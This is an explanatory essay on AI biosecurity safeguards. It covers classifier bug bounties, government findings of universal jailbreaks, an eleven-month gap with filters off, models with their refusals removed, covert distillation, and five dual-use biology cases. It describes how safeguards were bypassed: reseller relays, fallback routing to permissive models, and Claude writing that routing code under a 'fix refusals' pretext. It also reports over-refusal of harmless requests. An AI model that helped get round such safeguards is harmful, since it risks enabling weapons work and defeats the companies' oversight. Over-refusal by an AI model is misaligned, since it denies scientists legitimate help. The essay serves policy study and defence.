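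A failed search also cannot show that there is nothing to find. By the statistical rule of three, zero successes in 1,736 hours is still consistent with a true rate of up to one success in about 580 hours. Participants in the 2025 public challenge together put in about 580 hours in little more than a day.

Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage design without a probe and found no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

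### Private bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since the public challenge, both companies have done most of their bounty testing in private. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for breaking unreleased classifiers. On 22 May 2025, the day it launched Opus 4, Anthropic moved the researchers to the new model. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 and is open all year to accepted applicants. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

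OpenAI's programmes have similar terms. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered vetted testers $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the rewards and added the condition that the attack must not set off moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI cut the challenge to five questions for GPT-5.5. In July, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the challenge a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

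OpenAI did not say in any of these announcements how many people took part, how many hours they spent or what they found. The higher reward could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that $25,000 attracted too few good testers. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own bounty programme could fail if a universal jailbreak is worth more to someone else than to the company.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, a better result than its forecast that one would be available on up to one day in five. Bounty hunters and outside testers had privately found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. Investigators it hired had found none for sale or in private forums, though Anthropic admits that they may not have gained access to the right places. The company lists "de-emphasizing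 offline monitoring" among its changes since 2025. Less checking of stored conversations would make it harder to notice an attacker who had found a jailbreak and kept it secret.

### What government testers found

UK AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its staff had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, though the effort required had risen sharply for some systems. The institute compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

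Seven hours is much less than the 33 hours that the fastest winner of Anthropic's public challenge needed, but the two figures cover different systems and questions, and the institute's testers break safeguards professionally. Anthropic has often found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a hard science exam, where two attacks cut Opus 4's score from 74% to 49% and 32%. UK AISI, however, reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. Companies therefore can't rely on jailbreaks to degrade the answers experts get, though clumsy jailbreaks may do so.

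Protection also varied by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to get past safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most of their safeguarding effort into biology. The institute also found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack.

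Anthropic gave the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve the system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, three weeks after launch. Access had been suspended for most of that time, so the public had been able to use the model for only a few days.

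### Repairing a weakness

When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier on them. In a trial, the company trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of about 16,000 attack prompts and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

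The repair made the classifier block more of a set of difficult biology questions that a scientist might well ask, raising the share from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more training on harmless advanced biology could undo most of the increase.

This method works best when the next attack resembles the last one. Anthropic had hoped to make repairs of this kind in ten days, and it allowed weeks or months for weaknesses that needed a new kind of defence. The attacks that led to the exchange classifier needed a new kind of defence. By February 2026 the company had acknowledged that repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, but it did not say how long.

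A June 2026 repair to Fable 5's separate safeguards against hacking shows the same pattern. The retrained classifier blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more routine programming.

### The cost of wrongful refusals

A classifier scores each exchange, and its developer sets the threshold score at which the system blocks it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. As a result, an attack that barely gets past the classifier tends to reach harmless material first.

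Before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers blocked either the question or the answer for 72.3% of the questions in a virology exam, and presented this as evidence of good coverage. The result can also be seen as a failure, because the exam left out some clearly hazardous material, and a virologist with ordinary questions like the exam's could expect the classifiers to block most of them.

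Fable 5 had a much wider margin than earlier models. The day after launch, Claburn (2026) reported complaints that it was refusing harmless requests, in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Anthropic had said that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05% in the January paper, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers also cover hacking and nearly all of biology and chemistry.

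Another new classifier, aimed at people developing rival AI models, at first acted without notifying the user. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the classifier's interventions visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its safeguards. Users can now at least know they are getting a weaker answer and why. Anthropic still blocks some requests on the Fable models instead of passing them to a weaker model.

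Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer has to improve the rules or the training. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier this way in August 2026. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. Some cases will stay difficult however good the rules are. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

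### False alarms from the nuclear classifier

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to build a separate classifier for nuclear weapons. The agency knows what a worrying conversation looks like but keeps much of that knowledge secret. After testing Claude for a year, it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on several hundred invented conversations, and the NNSA checked the results.

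The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These three figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, whereas almost none are in real traffic. The perfect score on harmless conversations therefore comes from a small number of them. If there were 100, for instance, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would overwhelm reviewers if it held across ordinary traffic.

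Anthropic then ran the classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool that summarises many flagged conversations together, which made it clear that they were about current events. Anthropic says the classifier has also caught content that was a real concern, such as deliberately alarming prompts from its own testers, who did not know that the classifier was running.

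## Traffic without filters: contractor chats and open-weight models

Bounty hunters who attack Constitutional Classifiers test how hard it is to get past a classifier that is running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a review of the dangers its models pose, disclosed on 14 August that the biology classifiers did not run on part of the company's traffic for eleven months. Open-weight models, which run outside any developer's monitoring, are a larger gap.

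### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

The unfiltered traffic came from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Some contractors do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access between May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers, and April 2026. They produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

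The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from these platforms for eleven months, which is also what they would have seen if there had been no misuse.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB ...", meaning people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. It added that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the access.

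Anthropic is much stricter with customers than it was on the feedback platforms, where it relaxed the classifiers without adequate vetting. When it exempts a customer from the classifiers, it does the vetting itself, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. In an October 2024 plan still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called vetting a "compensating control" for relaxing other safeguards.

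A separate incident on the same platforms involved fewer people but a stronger model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights or any customer data.

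### What the later search could find

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent on the feedback platforms during the gap. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could be dual-use research, but no clearly concerning misuse.

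The search was weakest on the red-teaming conversations, because staff read only a random 30 of those that Sonnet 5 had flagged, or about 8%. They found nothing, but by the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a problem in up to about one in ten of the flagged conversations, or nearly 40. Yet a red-teaming job was the route that Anthropic thought an attacker could have used, and it would have provided an innocent reason to ask dangerous questions.

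Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, attributes this reasoning to the company's assumption that an attacker would need help over weeks. But the contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, so short conversations could still add up to a lot of contact. Someone could have asked one modest question a day for months. Staff counting flagged conversations would miss this unless they also grouped the conversations by person.

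In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi doubts that an attacker would need weeks of help, because a group stuck on one problem might need only one answer. Anthropic has acknowledged that this objection applies more to experts than to novices.

Misuse during the gap still seems unlikely. Few people want such weapons, and one of them would have had to take a job with a vendor and then discover that nothing was blocking biology questions. Anthropic's failure to notice the gap for eleven months is more troubling. The company now thinks other, similar gaps are more likely to exist. In February 2026 it had rated the risk from its models in this area as very low, without considering the feedback platforms. It has since raised that rating to low.

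Thezvi agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main worry, and thinks anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way around them rather than a jailbreak. Bug bounties do little to find such gaps, because testers attack a system with its classifiers on. A simpler check would be to send known dangerous test questions through every route to the model and confirm that the classifier flags them.

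The effect of a missing classifier also depends on how reliably the model refuses on its own. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that this reliability can vary between versions of one model. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model on requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models SecureBio had tested the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. All the versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so a customer would not have noticed the weakness, but nothing would have compensated for it on a platform without classifiers.

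Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. No outsider has checked Anthropic's account. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power in April to request an external review of its risk reports, but did not request one for this report.

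### Models with their refusals removed

Anthropic could at least go back and search its contractors' conversations. The developer of an open-weight model has none to search.

In April 2026 researchers from NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre, showed members of the US House of Representatives what AI models can do once their refusals are disabled. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account of the closed-door session. Lawmakers could try several American and foreign models, whose names the organisers concealed. Someone had already disabled the part of each model that produces refusals, so nobody needed a special prompt. NCITE calls such models "abliterated", while the committee called them "jailbroken".

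In NCITE's research, users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan a mass-casualty attack on a public event. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Representative Gabe Evans said the models without safeguards also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Representative Andy Ogles was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain.

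The demonstration showed that people can remove a model's refusals and that the modified model will answer almost anything. It did not measure how much the model would help an attacker, since an alarming answer may be wrong or may only repeat what is in an encyclopedia. The concern is more immediate for attacks that need little expertise, where even a mediocre plan might help. NCITE also found that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards, which is more informative than the demonstration because it concerns what people do.

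The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains why developers struggle to protect a model after releasing its weights. Users can often remove a classifier that comes with the model. They can also undo refusal training, often cheaply, by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). The same problem affects specialised biology models, such as those that work with proteins, because developers usually release them as open-weight models. These models are also smaller than leading chatbots, which makes them easier to share and modify.

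The risk also depends on how capable open models are. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* goes further and rates GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as capable as Mythos 5, but it offers no test results to support this opinion. Zhipu's behaviour before it released GLM 5.3 suggests that the company could still learn from American models, at least about hacking.

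### Copying a model without its safeguards

Zhipu was one of several companies that Anthropic caught training models on Claude's answers. This method, called distillation, is common and often legitimate. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. Anthropic objects to large covert campaigns that use fraudulent accounts, often through resellers. Its September 2026 misuse report describes campaigns that seven laboratories based in China have run since February. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than the feedback contractors had produced in eleven months.

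Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student. The classifiers stay with Anthropic, and the student refuses requests only if it is trained to. Claude's capabilities carry over much better. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can bring a student closer to dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which improves its performance on almost every task.

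If that is right, a biology classifier cannot prevent this kind of loss, because a developer can copy the useful ability from answers about programming. Anthropic has therefore tried to make the answers less useful for training. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases the notes Claude writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the defences clearly reduced what those models gained in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

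Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its mixed results in biology are easier to trust because they do not make its own defences look good. They also do not establish how much dangerous biology a student model learns. Distillation makes it easier for a less careful developer to catch up, but that is not evidence that any particular open-weight model can help someone build a weapon.

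### Do strict filters reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

Critics of strict filters argue that blocked users will go to another model, so the filters inconvenience scientists while attackers get help from a model that nobody monitors.

Zhipu is the clearest documented case. It first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, but the model's safeguards degraded the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. Opus 4.6 is an older Anthropic model, so Anthropic could address part of the problem itself. But Zhipu was a well-funded developer collecting training data, and a lone attacker may not compare safeguards as carefully or have as many accounts.

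How much a filter achieves depends on how many blocked users switch and how good their second choice is. As a simple model:

share of harmful help prevented = 1 − (share of blocked users who switch × quality of the alternative)

Quality here means how much help the alternative gives compared with the blocked model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of blocked users switch to the alternative. The filter then prevents 73% of the harmful help if the alternative is 30% as helpful, 28% if it is 80% as helpful, and 10% if it is equally helpful.

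The formula may understate the value of a filter when a task has many steps. A model that is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps gets all ten right about 60% of the time, while one that is right 80% of the time at each step does so only about 11% of the time. A novice who cannot spot the errors, such as the wrong DNA sequences in the 2025 laboratory trial, would be much worse off with the second model. An expert can correct such errors, and so would lose less by switching to it.

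The formula also leaves out detection. A company can ban a user, keep the evidence and warn others, but it can't see what the user does after moving to a downloaded model. Driving people away can therefore make them harder to detect, though a company that answered dangerous questions to keep watching them would be supplying the help itself.

On this evidence, strict filters on the strongest models are worth having while the alternatives are clearly weaker, but the benefit is temporary because it shrinks as the alternatives improve. Anthropic's risk report reflects both sides of the dispute. As thezvi notes, it assesses both the total risk from the company's models and the risk they add given that other developers' models exist. This added risk shrinks as open-weight models improve, even though the world becomes no safer.

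### Training data and DNA orders

If users can strip out refusals, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material by removing it from the pretraining data, the large body of text or biological data from which a model first learns. Restoring the missing knowledge often takes much more computing power than undoing refusal training. Some developers have cited such filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights.

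The AI Security Institute tested training-data filtering on open-weight protein models in October 2026. Filtering weakened the targeted dual-use ability while other abilities largely survived, but the protection did not necessarily last when someone fine-tuned the model. Filtering is therefore a stronger obstacle to a person who uses a downloaded model as it is than to a team that has the missing data and knows how to train on it. Earlier research on language models had also found filtering selective. For those models, Anthropic's work on distillation suggests a further difficulty, because a model that reasons well may be able to work from documents the user supplies.

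Other proposals do not depend on the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and verify the customer's identity. This screening works the same way whether the customer planned the order with Claude, an abliterated model or a textbook. It also applies at a stage where the biology teams in Anthropic's Mythos 5 trial reported the least help from AI.

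DNA screening has gaps too. An attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen, and a model might help disguise an order, so it matters whether models refuse requests like those in SecureBio's test. Screening also does not prevent attacks that use chemical weapons, explosives or hacking. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers mistakes by the distributors of AI models as well as by developers and governments. A distributor whose site hosts modified models can decline to host one whose refusals someone has removed, although copies already downloaded would remain in use.

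ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence and distinguishes lone attackers from states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can often train its own specialists, run its own laboratories and make its own DNA. The analysts therefore conclude that other governments mostly have to rely on deterrence against states.

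## Five biology research cases on Claude

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists who had used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. As far as the company knows, no private firm had made such a disclosure before. Anthropic had designed most of its safeguards to stop novices, but these users were working scientists. In four of the five cases, a state funded the research or had ties to the laboratory.

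Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. The company does not offer Claude in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and all five cases involved people who had bypassed the controls that enforce its regional limits.

### A blocked grant application

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants proposed to study changes that affect how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The proposal was for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger biological property. Such research can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

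The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic staff still opened an investigation because the military link worried them.

It led them to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists, with ties to civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The grant request would normally have gone through this platform too.

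### What the platform hid

The platform sent its traffic through US infrastructure to get past Anthropic's regional blocks. It also used a zero data retention service, so Anthropic's staff had no conversations to read afterwards. They could not compare a scientist's questions from different weeks or find out how much Claude had helped with the requests it answered.

Anthropic could see more of what the platform's developers were doing, because they also used Claude to build and maintain the service, and this use fell outside the zero data retention arrangement. They got access through grey-market resellers and accounts with made-up identities. A reseller obtains access to a model and sells it on, so the AI company sees the reseller's account and not the customer behind it. Many resellers run thousands of accounts, opened with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen credentials. That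 hid who the developers were, but Anthropic still had the text of their conversations, in which the developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to the classifier's blocks.

As a result, Anthropic learned a good deal about how the platform worked but much less about what most of the scientists did with it. Dozens of researchers used the service, but many of them may have been doing nothing that would worry a biosecurity specialist.

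The scientists may also have had less privacy than they expected. Anthropic found that some reseller networks save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data. Anthropic does not report that this platform did so, but an agreement that stops Anthropic from keeping a conversation does not bind the reseller.

The developers built the fallback, which sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so that their customers would not be blocked. Gounder (2026), a physician, points out in the newsletter article *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not name the competitor or say whether its model answered. Gounder also writes that the group rerouted the chikungunya request, but Anthropic describes only how the fallback worked in general, so it is not clear that the application reached the other model.

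### Back within days

At the end of its investigation in May, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. It also shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities.

The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the developers were using the platform again through consumer subscriptions they had registered under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that had zero data retention.

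The developers then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they ran a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. A biology classifier is unlikely to flag code that routes requests.

The safeguard had worked in one sense, since the operator was now trying to keep dangerous requests away from Claude. But those requests were going to models more likely to answer them. Zhipu similarly moved to weaker safeguards after it gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking abilities.

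The chikungunya research also continued. Claude later helped edit its written results, from which Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, not a gain. That wording could be a disguise, or it could be accurate, because weakened viruses are useful for making vaccines. Anthropic does not say which it believes. The company says it "disrupted" the activity, meaning that it closed accounts, but it had no power over the laboratory.

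Other operators have been just as hard to remove. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of reseller accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against the whole group. It can also require users to prove their identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. These checks make it harder for banned users to return, but Anthropic has not published anything showing how much harder.

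### Bird flu research on weaker models

Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to study how highly pathogenic avian influenza (bird flu) viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. Roughly half of confirmed human cases are fatal, but the viruses do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Research on what might make them spread more efficiently could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone make one or lead to a laboratory accident.

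The researcher appeared to belong to a credible institution, and the data suggested that the group had physical access to virus samples. But the researcher connected through rented servers in the United States and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about the scientific literature, the study plan, data analysis and writing up the results.

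The researcher sent all of these messages to Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, to Claude Haiku 4.5. Both belong to the company's weakest class of models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic argues that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these weaker ones. The choice of Haiku fits this explanation, since someone who only wanted to replace Sonnet 4 would more likely have picked a newer Sonnet. But Anthropic does not report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked, and cost could also explain the choice.

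Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and "primarily clerical", but the same estimate includes coming up with study ideas and designing studies, which few scientists would call clerical. The better reason to think the help was limited is that neither model can do biology research at an expert's level. However, this researcher was already an expert who could discard the bad suggestions, and evidently found the rest useful enough to keep talking to Claude for several weeks. Claude probably saved time. It is much harder to judge whether it also enabled the group to do anything it couldn't have done alone, especially as the plan was at a very early stage.

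### An application written in an hour

A reseller ran another account as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, though it looked like a single user. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Someone had created the account with a random email address shortly before using it, and Anthropic traced the operator's logins to servers that a banned group of accounts had also used.

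One of these customers had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It was for a state-associated laboratory that proposed to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, in high-containment facilities. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the contingency plans.

The classifier did not block any of this because the project's stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus. But knowing how these viruses resist the immune system would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that resistance.

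Anthropic doesn't separately estimate the uplift in this case. An hour is a very short time for a complete application, but speed doesn't show that the science was good, and the laboratory would still have needed funding, staff and months of work to carry out the proposal. The case also shows a limit of the fallback on Claude Fable 5. By August, Fable 5's blocked biology requests went to Opus 5, the weaker model that wrote this application and is capable enough to be useful for a request like this one.

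### Toxins that the classifier was never meant to stop

The last two cases concerned toxins, which can harm people but cannot spread from one person to another. Several toxins have medical uses. Doctors now treat migraine with tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, which was once part of several countries' weapons programmes.

In one case, a researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom components from many kinds of animals, and then to develop software for improving those components. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, and the work was part of a state-supported programme. But the atlas covered paralysing compounds as well as pain-relieving ones, and some of the compounds derive from export-controlled toxins. The researcher presumably knew about the dual-use risks of protein design, having cited articles about them.

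In the other, a researcher in a national research programme used a computer to redesign a range of toxins and worked on a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to be vague about the toxin and the viral proteins. Anthropic counts this among the secrets that scientists disclose to an AI model by accident, because the company could learn what the reports' readers would not. Vagueness in reports to a funder is at least unusual, though scientists may have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work, such as fear of competitors.

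The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended. The company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. A classifier strict enough to block these two projects would also block a lot of drug research.

In the bird flu case, the researcher used only weak models, and Anthropic could argue that the help was small. The toxin researchers met few blocks, and Anthropic does not say which models they used or how much help they got. It says only that the dual-use work it has found ranges from organising documents to real acceleration of research. The public therefore knows the least about uplift in the toxin cases, where the classifier also did the least to limit it.

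Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May for breaking its regional rules. The bans did not mean Anthropic had judged the research dangerous. A scientist who did the same work under their own name in a supported country would not have broken those rules.

### Was any of it weapons work?

Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence of significant dual-use research by state actors of concern, who routinely get round its access controls. It says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, but that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning.

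Two outside experts who read the report before publication went further. Andrew Weber, the former US defence official, described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI to create dangerous pathogens. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, also refers to "bad actors" in its first sentence. Anthropic contributed to this reading by listing the cases under biological misuse and calling the people its report covers threat actors.

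Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate and threaten public health, so a laboratory could be studying them for that reason alone. A military institute may also have an innocent reason, since the US military funds research on infectious diseases that endanger its troops. Koblentz would judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and independent evidence that the country had such a programme.

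Koblentz is right that an interest in chikungunya proves nothing. Anthropic's narrower concern rests on the combination of a military institute and research that might make the virus more dangerous. Together these are a better reason for suspicion than either alone, but they fall far short of the evidence on Koblentz's list. Anthropic may have some of that evidence in its files. Withholding names protects scientists who may be innocent, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's suspicions against the public record.

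The disguised accounts are weaker evidence of weapons work than they seem. Koblentz said that evasion could point to a secret programme, or to scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already had. By Bayes' rule, evasion should raise suspicion only if weapons researchers evade the blocks more often than other scientists do. Where Anthropic does not offer Claude, every scientist who uses it has evaded a block, so evasion alone does not change the odds that a user is working on weapons. Concealment beyond what access requires, such as the vague progress reports, is stronger evidence.

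Anthropic's wider search may offer a rough starting point for estimating the odds. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many, and the search may have missed work done under zero data retention.

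Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of those 35 efforts served a weapons programme, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 34, and that weapons projects are five times as likely as other projects to have a military sponsor. The odds for a project with a military sponsor would then be 5 to 34, or about 13%. That might well be enough to justify a ban, because a scientist who loses an account can find another tool, while a missed weapons programme could lead to many deaths. It would not be nearly enough to justify calling the scientist a weapons developer. Anthropic told Volz that it had erred on the side of caution for much the same reason, and its decision to ban the accounts and withhold the names is consistent with this reasoning.

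The starting odds of misuse are not negligible either. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cited in an August post on Fable 5's safeguards, judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Summaries of the cases have tended to make them sound more alarming than they do in Anthropic's account. Gounder writes that the bird flu researcher spent weeks trying to turn the virus into a strain that spreads better between people, whereas Anthropic describes very early planning for work in animals. Gounder also says the orthopoxvirus application aimed to help the viruses evade immune defences, but Anthropic says it was mainly about weakening the viruses.

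Anthropic's five cases also reveal little about whether AI will help amateurs, because they involved people who already had the skills. They bear instead on the danger of faster work in established laboratories. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In the survey, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. The specialists' main worry was that AI would make it easier for less skilled people and states.

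Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the activity and publishing it, but objected that both steps were voluntary. No US policy requires developers to assess advanced models for biological risks at the level of national security. Inglesby wants the government to review the most powerful models. That review could measure a model's ability in biology, but it would not have revealed the platform behind the chikungunya request, because Anthropic found the platform by investigating its users.

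### Trusted access for biologists

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that if a classifier cannot determine from the text whether a toxin is meant for a medicine or a weapon, the company has to consider who is asking. It therefore wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted access programmes. It says a provider also needs to retain some data to notice when a verified user misuses that access.

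Anthropic was already exempting some individually vetted customers from its classifiers in May 2025. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program is meant for the profession as a whole. Participants can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. All of Anthropic's other safeguards still apply to them. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and when it launched the model in September, it gave access only to a set of American organisations. Later that autumn, it offered the next version to vetted organisations through a similar programme, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

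In August Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists around the world, and required the head of each laboratory to verify their position at an academic or nonprofit institution. Even with this verification, biologists and chemists on the plan had to use Opus-class models, because the Fable models still blocked professional biology.

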